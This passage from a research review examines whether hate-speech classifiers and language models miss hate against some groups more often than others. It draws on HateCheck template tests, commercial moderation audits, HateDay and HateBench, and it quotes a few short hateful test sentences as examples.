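*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) instead sets the thresholds of seven classifiers so that each flags the same share of comments as people labelled toxic. If people labelled 8% of comments toxic, each classifier flags its top-scoring 8%. Each classifier then has as many false negatives as false positives, so it can't miss fewer toxic comments just by flagging more. The paper also runs all seven at their usual thresholds, such as 0.6 for Detoxify.

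Results at the thresholds that sites use are still needed when models are compared at matched error rates. In the worked example, the FPR is zero at thresholds of both 0.25 and 0.5, but the classifier misses none of the hate against the subgroup at 0.25 and 75% of it at 0.5. A researcher who matched models at an FPR of zero and chose the lowest threshold that achieved it would find no missed hate. Matched rates show how well a model could work with a suitable threshold, but it may work less well for a site that keeps the default.

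Comparisons between groups also need enough hateful texts about each group. If a classifier misses 12 of 48 hateful texts, its FNR is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 37%. More texts would narrow the interval, but the groups might still not be comparable, because a test's hateful texts about one group may be more explicit than those about another. A difference in FNR could then come from the texts as well as the classifier.

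## Do models miss hate against some groups more often? Tests with identical sentences

Researchers can rule out other differences between texts by putting different group names into the same sentence, with the same correct label. If a model catches "Muslims are disgusting" but misses the same sentence about women, the group name must be the reason.

Dixon and colleagues' templates already worked this way, but they served mainly to study wrongful flags, and nobody had checked their labels. *HateCheck* covers many more ways of expressing hate. It consists of 29 "functional tests", each for one thing a hate speech model should be able to do, such as recognising a threat or recognising hate phrased as a question. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes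 "I love immigrants". Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate.

Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 sentences and had five trained annotators label each one. On 22 sentences, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these along with every other sentence from the same templates, so that no group would lose more sentences than another. That left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless. They cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

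Some of the sentences exist only for certain groups, such as sentences with reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song counted 421 templates that exist in the same form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. Only the 2,947 sentences made from these templates allow a strict comparison.

### The first results

Röttger and colleagues tested four models in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT that they had trained on the two collections of tweets Sap and colleagues examined for dialect bias. The other two were commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. For Perspective, they applied a threshold of 0.5 to the "identity attack" score, which is closer to a measure of hate speech than the toxicity score is.

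| Model | Hateful sentences classified correctly | Harmless sentences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller collection | 75.5% | 36.0% |
| BERT, larger collection | 65.5% | 48.5% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% |

The harmless sentences are hard by design, so the models would flag a much smaller share of ordinary harmless comments. On the shared templates, the share of correct answers for each group was:

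| Group | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |

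The first BERT model got 35% of the sentences about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. But these figures combine hateful and harmless sentences, so they measure accuracy, not recall. A low score could mean the model missed hate against a group, flagged harmless sentences about it, or both.

### How much of the error was missed hate

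The numbers of hateful and harmless templates put limits on the FNR. Let E be the number of sentences about a group that a model got wrong, out of 421. At most 96 of these errors can be wrongful flags, because there are only 96 harmless sentences. The remaining errors must be misses, so

(E − 96) / 325 ≤ FNR ≤ E / 325

The first BERT model missed hate against women more often than hate against any other group. It got 274 sentences about women wrong, so it missed between 178 and 274 of the 325 hateful ones, depending on how many of the errors were on non-hateful sentences. That is an FNR of 55% to 84%. It made the next most errors, 130, on sentences about trans people, so it missed at most 40% of the hate against any other group.

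The actual gap was wider, because many of the errors for the other groups must have been wrongful flags. The 96 harmless templates all come from five tests, which cover negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die"), neutral and positive statements about a group, and two kinds of reply to hate speech. The model wrongly flagged about 591 of the 762 sentences in those tests. Only 90 of the 762 don't use the shared templates, so at least 501 of the wrongful flags were on sentences that do. The model made 1,004 errors on the shared templates, so at most 503 were misses, and at least 178 of those were about women. The other six groups therefore had at most 325 misses among 1,950 hateful sentences, an average FNR of no more than 17%.

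The same limits put the second BERT model's FNR for hate against disabled people between 52% and 82%. That is higher than its FNR for hate against trans people, gay people, black people and Muslims, which was at most 40%. The ranges for women (32% to 62%) and immigrants (24% to 53%) overlap with the range for disabled people, so the published figures don't show which of these three groups had the highest FNR.

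Perspective's accuracy was almost the same for every group, with between 81 and 86 sentences wrong for each, but the share of hate it missed may still have differed. Its false negative rate for a group could have been anywhere from zero to about 25%, depending on how many of those errors were false positives.

The two BERT models differed only in their training data, so the data probably determined which group each model performed worst on. Both datasets include tweets labeled offensive or abusive rather than hateful, which Röttger and colleagues counted as non-hateful in training. If annotators tended to label sexist tweets offensive, the model would have learned to classify them as non-hateful. Röttger and colleagues did not trace the cause.

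### Nearly equal treatment with 91% of hate missed

SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful sentences in *HateCheck*. Its accuracy varied by less than five percentage points between groups, far less than either BERT model's. A program that flagged nothing would get all 96 harmless templates right and all 325 hateful ones wrong, so its accuracy would be 22.8% for every group. SiftNinja's accuracy was close to that for women and for disabled people, at 23.0% for each.

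SiftNinja wrongly flagged only about 69 sentences across the five harmless tests. Even if all of them had concerned the same group, SiftNinja would still have missed more than 70% of the hate against that group. An auditor who looked only at the differences between groups would rank SiftNinja above the first BERT model, which caught three quarters of the hateful sentences.

### Later models on the same sentences

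*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) gave three language models the *HateCheck* sentences in 2023 and asked whether each was hateful. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of the hateful sentences. The paper reports an "error rate" for GPT-3.5 of 47.6% for hate against women and at most 14.2% for any other group. Wang and Song cite this as a replication of the 2021 result.

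The figure of 47.6% seems to be the share of GPT-3.5's misses that were about women. It can't be an FNR, because missing 47.6% of the 373 hateful sentences about women in *HateCheck* would mean about 178 misses, while a recall of 98% leaves only about 50 for all groups together. The figures for the seven groups also add up to almost exactly 100%, and they fit a total of 63 misses, 30 of them about women. If so, GPT-3.5 missed 8% of the hate against women and at most 2.5% of the hate against any other group. The gap is still clear, but much smaller than the published figure suggests.

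Of the other two models in the study, Falcon missed 57% of the hateful sentences, and its errors were spread almost evenly over the groups. Llama 2 caught almost all the hateful sentences, so its miss rate could not differ much between groups, but it correctly classified only 46% of the harmless sentences.

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, ran *HateCheck* on three widely used moderation systems in spring 2025, using only the systems' hate categories:

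| System | Hateful sentences missed (of 2,563) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 1,165) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 494 | 31 |
| Perspective | 482 | 249 |

OpenAI's service missed none of the hateful sentences, so it had no gap between groups on this test. The result is weaker evidence that models can avoid unequal misses on other texts, because *HateCheck* had been public for years and developers can train a model on its sentences or similar ones.

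Since Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective with the same score and threshold, its FNR on *HateCheck* had risen from 10.5% to 18.8%, while the share of harmless sentences it flagged had fallen from 52% to 21%. Willats and colleagues don't break these results down by group.

They also put three new groups into the templates: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture whose members identify with animal characters. The published accuracy and F1 imply that Perspective missed about 92% of the hateful sentences about these groups, Llama Guard 3 about 73% and OpenAI's service about 14%. Most definitions of hate speech don't cover attacks on these groups, so many of these "misses" may be what the developers intended. A test with identical sentences reveals bias only if the correct label is the same for every group. Willats and colleagues work for a company that offers a competing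 system, which customers can adapt by rewriting its policy.

### Other languages, other groups

Women are not the worst-served group everywhere. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, extended the test to ten languages with 36,582 sentences, in a project that Jigsaw commissioned. They tested a multilingual model that they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. For three languages they published results by group, as the average of the F1 for hateful and for harmless sentences:

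| Group | French | Mandarin | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.9 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| Immigrants | 66.8 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| Black people | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Gay people | 56.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 |

The lowest score was for gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and black people in Mandarin. Women and immigrants had the two highest scores in all three languages, likely because the Spanish tweets in the training data came from a competition on detecting hate against immigrants and women. These scores combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how much hate the model missed.

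*HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,884 test sentences for Hindi, with target groups that matter in India, such as Dalits and Pakistanis. A model trained on one Hindi dataset classified 64% of the sentences about Muslims correctly but only 24% of those about Bangladeshis. A model of the same design trained on another dataset did worst on sentences about "eunuchs", the paper's term for a gender minority, and Perspective did worst on those about British people. Each group has between 493 and 653 sentences, so the comparison is less strict than with the shared English templates.

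Das and colleagues also tested sentences that mix Hindi and English or their scripts. The first model missed all 310 hateful sentences in Hindi written with Latin letters, a common way of typing the language online. Such misses can affect every group, but they put the most people at risk where this spelling is common.

The newest suites cover Southeast Asia. *SGHateCheck* (2024) has tests in Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added 13,579 checked sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used national laws to help choose the groups, so the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV. The models tested on *SEAHateCheck* had particular trouble with slang and implicit hate.

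### Four language models in 2026

Wang and Song, who queried their models in September 2026, isolated the effect of the group name more carefully than the earlier tests had. They gave four language models every *HateCheck* sentence and asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. For the shared templates they then calculated each group's "excess error":

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h) ]

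T is the set of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the other six groups. Suppose there are four hateful templates, and a model misses two of the sentences about women, one of the sentences about Muslims and nothing else. Its FNR for women is 50%, and its average FNR for the other six groups is 1 in 24, or about 4%. The excess FNR for women is about 46 percentage points.

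Wang and Song calculated the excess separately for the 325 hateful and the 96 harmless templates, so their results don't mix the two errors as the 2021 figures do. All four models did well overall, yet three of them missed significantly more hate against women:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess FNR for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Templates missed for women but caught for other groups |
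|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 2 |

Hy4 and DeepSeek were both roughly ten times as likely to miss a hateful sentence when it was about women as when it was about another group, although the gaps in percentage points were small compared with those of 2021. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 templates when they were about women, an FNR of about 9%. That was 8.3 points above its average for the other six groups, which was about 1%. DeepSeek missed about 5% of the hateful sentences about women and about 0.5% of the others.

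Many of the sentences Hy4 missed were plain, such as "Women are just so sickening." Others contained profanity or deliberate misspellings. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, with an excess FNR of 2.9 points. No other excess FNR was clearly different from zero for any model or group.

MiniMax had the smallest gap between groups but also the lowest balanced accuracy, 0.953. Balanced accuracy weights both error rates equally, so since MiniMax misses almost no hate speech, it must flag about 9% of the harmless sentences. Its gap may therefore be small partly because it flags more sentences overall. Its errors include flagging 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it.

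### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song compared the reasons a model gave for its labels on different versions of the same template. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech because it expressed strong aversion to them as a group. GLM described a threat to murder "that woman" as an exaggerated expression of frustration, but recognised the same threat against "that trans person" as hateful.

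To see how common this was, they searched the models' reasons for set phrases. Hy4, DeepSeek and GLM denied that the sentence targeted a group, or treated it as a personal matter, in 56% to 73% of their reasons for missed sentences about women. For correctly classified sentences from the same templates, the share was at most 7%. Hy4 treated the sentence about women as personal but cited protected status for at least one other group in 22 of its 30 missed templates, as did DeepSeek in 9 of 16 and GLM in 4 of 6.

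The stated reasons may not be what produced the labels, because language models often give explanations that don't match their internal workings. Wang and Song acknowledge this and treat the reasons only as stated criteria. The reasons are still useful evidence, since a moderator using such a model may see them next to the labels and rely on them.

Changing the group in a sentence may change more than the target. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic, so a threat against the second is more likely to be about the group. This is a fair objection to some of the templates that single out one person, but it doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

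### A definition did not close the gap

The models might have missed the hate because the first prompt didn't say which groups count as protected. Wang and Song therefore repeated the test with *HateCheck*'s definition in the prompt, which lists both sex and gender identity. The excess FNR for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and barely changed for GLM. None of these changes was statistically significant.

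Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged, a somewhat stronger claim than their data supports. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition could have removed most of the gap or none of it. But with the definition, both models still missed significantly more hate against women. DeepSeek's output still described a threat to murder "that woman" as not targeting her as a member of a protected group, while labeling the same threat against each of the other six groups hate speech.

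The definition mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and it raised Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant increase. The model missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. Leaving a group out of a prompted model's policy can therefore unintentionally increase misses, even if the model would otherwise have protected that group.

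The models' confidence scores were no lower for errors about women than for errors about other groups, so sending low-confidence cases to a human moderator would not single out the missed misogyny.

### Wrongful flags under the same test

Differences in wrongful flags between groups mostly disappeared when the wording was the same. Across all of *HateCheck*'s harmless sentences, GLM had an FPR of 10.4% for those about black people and at most 3.6% for those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 wrongful flags on sentences about black people were for reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. On the shared templates, GLM's excess FPR for black people was 3.6 points.

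That remaining gap amounts to three or four sentences. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8, so the gap could be due to chance, especially since Wang and Song examined 28 combinations of model and group. The test has only 96 harmless templates, so it is less able to detect a small gap in wrongful flags than in misses.

The result means that the models were reacting to the slurs rather than to the mere mention of black people, which calls for a different remedy. The wrongful flags can still do harm, because people who use a reclaimed slur among themselves lose their posts if a model flags it, and members of groups without reclaimed slurs don't face that risk.

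### What identical sentences leave out

Wang and Song tested only English sentences and four models from Chinese developers, with no current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They argue that the weakness is "structural" because it appeared in BERT in 2021 and again in modern language models. The evidence is mixed. The gap was at least 15 percentage points in the first BERT model, but 8.3 in the worst of the 2026 models and almost zero in MiniMax. The multilingual model of 2022 also did comparatively well on sentences about women.

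The sentences are artificial and short, averaging about nine words in the original suite. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and that *HateCheck* should supplement, not replace, tests on real hate speech. A bad result is more informative, because a model that misses a plain sentence such as "Women are just so sickening" is unlikely to do better when people express the same idea less directly.

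Using the same wording for every group also excludes hate that only makes sense for one of them, such as sexist tropes, antisemitic codes and jokes about disability. A model could treat all seven groups alike on *HateCheck* and still miss more hate against women in practice because it doesn't recognise sexist tropes. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding such material, as well as abuse that targets more than one characteristic. One of their interviewees said the abuse she received as a black woman was both racialised and gendered, which a template with a single group name can't reproduce.

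Researchers have used language models to write test sentences that sound more like real posts. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate new examples for the original groups and most of the original functions, and a second model to check them. Ng and colleagues generated 19,802 sentences in a similar way, with separate prompts for each group and function. But the wording of these sentences is no longer the same for every group, so a difference in FNR could again come from differences in the texts.

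The two kinds of test are most useful together. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a low average AUC for hate against women, which agrees with the results for Hy4 and DeepSeek. But only the tests with identical sentences show that the word "women" can itself cause a model to miss hate.

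## Missed hate in real posts and commercial moderation services

People rarely attack two groups in the same words, so the amount of hate a site misses depends on the posts it receives and on how its classifier handles group names. Tests on real posts and commercial moderation services are therefore closer to what the targets of hate experience than tests with sentences that differ only in the group named. But their results are harder to interpret, because posts about one group may be less explicit than posts about another.

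### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, researchers sent more than five million queries in 2024 to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They drew the texts from Borkan and colleagues' forum comments, HateXplain, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen. The hate in the forum comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while the other two datasets contain much more implicit hate. Each service scores several categories, so the researchers chose those that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them.

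Each cell gives the FPR followed by the FNR:

| Service | Forum comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 3.3% / 56.0% |
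| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

This report corrects the published rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen to an FPR of 3.3% and an FNR of 56%. The published rates, 5.6% and 33.2%, would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the same table lists 70.3%. The corrected rates fit both the listed accuracy and the F1. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit of four of the services by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, also gives the FNR as 56.0%.

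Perspective missed the most hate, 43% on average over the four datasets. OpenAI and Microsoft each missed 36%, Amazon 26% and Google 16%. Google also flagged 56% of harmless texts, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it detects hate well. Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all flagged 17% or 18% of harmless texts on average, so Amazon didn't miss less hate than the other two just by flagging more readily. Microsoft made more errors of both kinds than Amazon on every dataset except HateXplain.

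Amazon's lead may come partly from its training data. *Watching the Watchers* suggests that Amazon probably trained its service on the forum comments, since it scored almost perfectly on them. Perspective had a similar advantage, because Jigsaw published those comments. Jigsaw's documentation reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. The audit found an AUC of 0.97 on the forum comments, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

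All five services had their highest FNR on ToxiGen and their second highest on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. ToxiGen alone would be weak evidence that the services struggle with implicit hate, because a language model wrote its statements and the researchers often disagreed with its labels. But the corpus consists of real posts, and OpenAI and Perspective still missed more than half of the hate in it.

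These results describe the services as they were in 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the model the researchers tested, and in 2025 its service missed none of the hateful *HateCheck* sentences. Most of those sentences are explicit, so that result doesn't show whether the service still misses implicit hate.

### How identity words cause both errors

The researchers also measured how much each service's score depends on the group a sentence names. They replaced a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores. They did this for 34 terms in about 25,700 sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,200 from HateXplain.

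Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" added 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, though only in harmless sentences. Terms for Latinx people usually lowered the score compared with "white". When a group's name lowers the score, a service wrongly flags fewer posts about that group but is also more likely to miss hate against it.

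The researchers looked for the words that contributed to errors by masking words in misclassified texts and recording how the scores changed. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. In hateful texts that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores, as did "Asian" and "latin" for Microsoft and Perspective.

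A service that relies on identity words will flag harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that don't. In one ToxiGen statement, people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. The statement names no race and uses no slur, so such a service would probably miss it.

Two of the researchers also read 1,086 of the misses, sampled from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and assigned codes for the likely cause. Depending on the service, 19% to 28% of the codes were for implicit hate and 15% to 22% were for hate that the service had apparently treated as neutral description. Another 19% to 30% were for texts that the researchers considered unclear or not hateful, so the published FNRs probably count some correct decisions as misses.

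### Which groups the services fail

*Lost in Moderation* describes the FNRs for individual groups in words but doesn't tabulate them. In its results, most services missed a lot of hate against disabled people, and Microsoft in particular missed hate against Asian and Latinx people. The abstract instead emphasizes implicit hate against LGBTQ+ people. Without the rates, readers can't tell which of these groups had the highest FNR or how large the differences were.

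The figures published for each group are pinned AUCs. The researchers used equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group, which avoids the distortion that led Borkan and colleagues to abandon this metric. But it still falls whether a service scores harmless texts too high or hateful texts too low. The values for two of the eight groups show how much the choice of dataset matters:

| Service | LGBTQ+, HateXplain | LGBTQ+, ToxiGen | Women, HateXplain | Women, ToxiGen |
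|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90% | 69% | 86% | 86% |
| Google | 83% | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 49% | 76% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 95% | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Perspective | 89% | 73% | 89% | 90% |

Three of the five services did better for LGBTQ+ people than for any other group on HateXplain, where most posts are explicit. On ToxiGen, the value for LGBTQ+ people was 9 to 26 percentage points lower in all five services, while the values for women changed much less. Someone auditing the services with only HateXplain would have concluded that they served LGBTQ+ people well.

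The paper's table only partly supports its statement that women consistently received the most accurate moderation, followed by Black people. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's value for women was the lowest of its eight groups, and so was Amazon's value for Black people.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

A service can also treat groups unequally when it turns a score into a decision. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. The systems were two moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. Like the *HateCheck* sentences, these came from templates, so every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences.

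All systems except Perspective returned both a score and a yes-or-no decision. For each system and group, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a curve to the probability of a "yes" at each score s:

P(yes | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The decision boundary is −a/b, the score at which this probability reaches one half. If a system applied the same standard to everyone, the boundary would be the same for every group.

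The two moderation services had fixed boundaries, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral, while the chat models' boundaries varied. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asian people and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. If it scored a sentence about Christians and one about Asian people at 0.45, it would probably flag only the first. Its results for slurs are less certain because it often refused to score sentences containing them. Claude and GPT-4o had boundaries near zero for the worst slurs, so they flagged almost any sentence with one.

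A higher boundary doesn't necessarily mean more missed hate. If Mistral Large also gives higher scores to hate against Asian people, its FNR could be the same for both groups. Fasching and Lelkes point out that a fixed boundary doesn't guarantee equality either, because the scores can differ between groups. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81, but the same sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.42. With a boundary of 0.40, it probably missed many more of those about "woke people".

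Average scores across the seven systems were highest for hate about sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77). They were lowest for hate about ideology (0.56), education (0.56) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). Many hate speech policies don't cover these last three categories, so some of the low scores may be what the developers intended.

Mistral's moderation service had by far the highest average score on hateful sentences, 0.94. But it also gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan. This suggests that it was reacting largely to the group's name, which would partly explain its high scores on hateful sentences.

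### A representative day of Twitter

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of hate than platforms do. *HateDay* avoids this by sampling randomly from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, only 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

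The researchers tested Perspective, two language models and publicly available hate speech models, then examined the hateful tweets that the best model in each sample missed. They assumed that moderators would review the 200 highest-scoring tweets of the 20,000, or the top 1%, and counted every hateful tweet below those as a false negative.

This definition suits a platform with a fixed number of moderators, and it stops a model from lowering its FNR by flagging more. But it produces misses that no model could avoid. The Indian sample contains about 340 or 430 hateful tweets, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Even a perfect ranking could place only 200 of them in the top 1%, so at least 140 would count as false negatives. The Kenyan sample contains 31 hateful tweets, so a perfect ranking would miss none.

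In most samples, reviewing the top 1% caught only 20% to 40% of the hate, a false negative rate of 60% to 80%. Reviewing the top 10% caught 70% to 90% in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. For English, reviewing the top 10% would have meant reading 5.1 million tweets in one day.

The paper's headline comparison is less useful for judging misses because it uses average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall and depends heavily on how common hate is. Average precision was 9.4% on the tweets and 87.2% on *HateCheck*. More than two thirds of the English *HateCheck* sentences are hateful, so even a random ranking would score about 69% there, compared with less than 2% on the tweets.

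The researchers compared each target's share of the hateful posts that the models missed with its share of all hateful posts. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among the missed posts in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Attacks based on religion were under-represented in 10 samples, and attacks based on race in 8.

The result for gender is weak. If gender were equally likely to be over- or under-represented in each sample, it would be over-represented in seven or more of them about 39% of the time. The chance for ten or more is about 2%, so the results for politics and religion are unlikely to be due to chance. But those results depend on the definition of hate. The annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, while many definitions leave out political opinion.

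The researchers attribute many of the misses to the models' training data. In two thirds of the samples, political hate was much more common on Twitter than in academic datasets. Models did better where the targets of hate in those datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. These correlations are based on only 12 samples.

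### The case of 508 wrongful flags

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 hand-labelled texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. On these texts, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians. On posts written by people, its F1 was higher for gay people (0.804) than for straight people (0.757), the reverse of the order on the generated texts.

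A low F1 for gay people could mean that Perspective misses hate against them, that it flags harmless texts about them, or both. F1 combines the errors in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of hateful texts caught, FP the number of wrongful flags and FN the number of misses. Suppose a test has 100 hateful and 100 harmless texts about a group. A detector that catches 60 hateful texts and flags no harmless ones has an F1 of 120/160, or 0.75. A detector that catches 90 and wrongly flags 50 has an F1 of 180/240, also 0.75. The FNR is 40% for one and 10% for the other. (Shen and colleagues average this F1 with the corresponding value for harmless texts, which doesn't separate the errors either.)

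In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, a replication published in September 2026, Becker, Jongen and colleagues found that every detector but one did very badly on hate against gay people. When they looked at the decisions, they found that the problem was wrongful flags. Perspective had correctly flagged 87 texts and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose writer was glad to be gay.

With these counts, F1 barely changes with the amount of hate missed. If Perspective missed no hateful texts, its F1 would be 174/682, or 0.26. If it missed 87, for an FNR of 50%, its F1 would be 174/769, or 0.23. Someone who saw only the low score might lower the threshold to protect gay people better, which would add to the wrongful flags.

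Becker and colleagues trace the problem to their thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise each detector's overall F1. The problem disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the original study's results. The count of 595 texts that Perspective supposedly flagged also calls for caution. They had generated only 486 texts about each identity, so the count apparently includes texts from elsewhere. They also used a language model to label the generated texts. Its F1 against the original human labels was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only about 0.75 for texts about Asian people, so labelling errors could look like differences in how detectors treat groups.

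### How many hateful posts a comparison needs

If a classifier misses a share p of n hateful posts about a group, the 95% confidence interval for its FNR is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an FNR of 30% from 50 hateful posts, the square root is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 0.065. The margin is therefore about 13 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. The next table shows the margin for an FNR of 30% with the number of hateful texts in some of the test sets:

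| Test set and group | Hateful texts | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *HateDay*, all hate in Kenya | 31 | ±16 |
| *Lost in Moderation*, forum comments about Latinx people | 65 | ±11 |
| *Lost in Moderation*, ToxiGen statements about women | 101 | ±9 |
| *HateBench*, average identity | 107 | ±9 |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum*, each group | 666 | ±3.5 |
| *Lost in Moderation*, forum comments about women | 3,085 | ±1.6 |

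The margin of error is even wider for a difference between groups. If a classifier misses 30% of 50 hateful posts about one group and 45% of 50 about another, the gap is 15 points with a margin of about 19, so there may be no real difference. For a gap between 30% and 40%, it would take about 175 hateful posts per group for the interval to exclude zero. Eight groups also form 28 pairs, so one or two pairs would be expected to look significantly different by chance even if the classifier treated all eight groups alike.

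The FNR is calculated only from hateful texts and the FPR only from harmless ones, so a large test set can still have too few of either to give a reliable rate for a particular group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) compared language groups in an audit of a classifier for TikTok videos. The test set had 790 clips, including 74 whose language the software could not identify, but only 12 of those 74 were harmless. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of these 12 clips (17%) and 4 of the 46 harmless clips in English (9%). Neither this difference nor the differences in FNR were significant.

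Random samples of real posts make this problem worse. At the average rate in *HateDay*, a group that received a tenth of all hate would be the target of 7 tweets in every 10,000. Researchers would have to label about 71,000 tweets to find 50 hateful ones about that group. Most comparisons therefore use selected posts or texts written for the purpose, even though these may not resemble what a platform receives.

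*Navigating the digital spectrum* has one of the larger samples of posts written by people, with 666 hateful and 666 harmless texts for each of ten groups, selected from an existing collection. The researchers asked eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families whether each text was hate speech against a named group, and varied the wording of the question. The average AUC was 0.57 for women and 0.58 for Black people, compared with 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. Chance is unlikely to explain the low averages for women and Black people, because with this many texts a single model's AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. The posts about women may still have been harder to classify.

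### Where the studies agree and conflict

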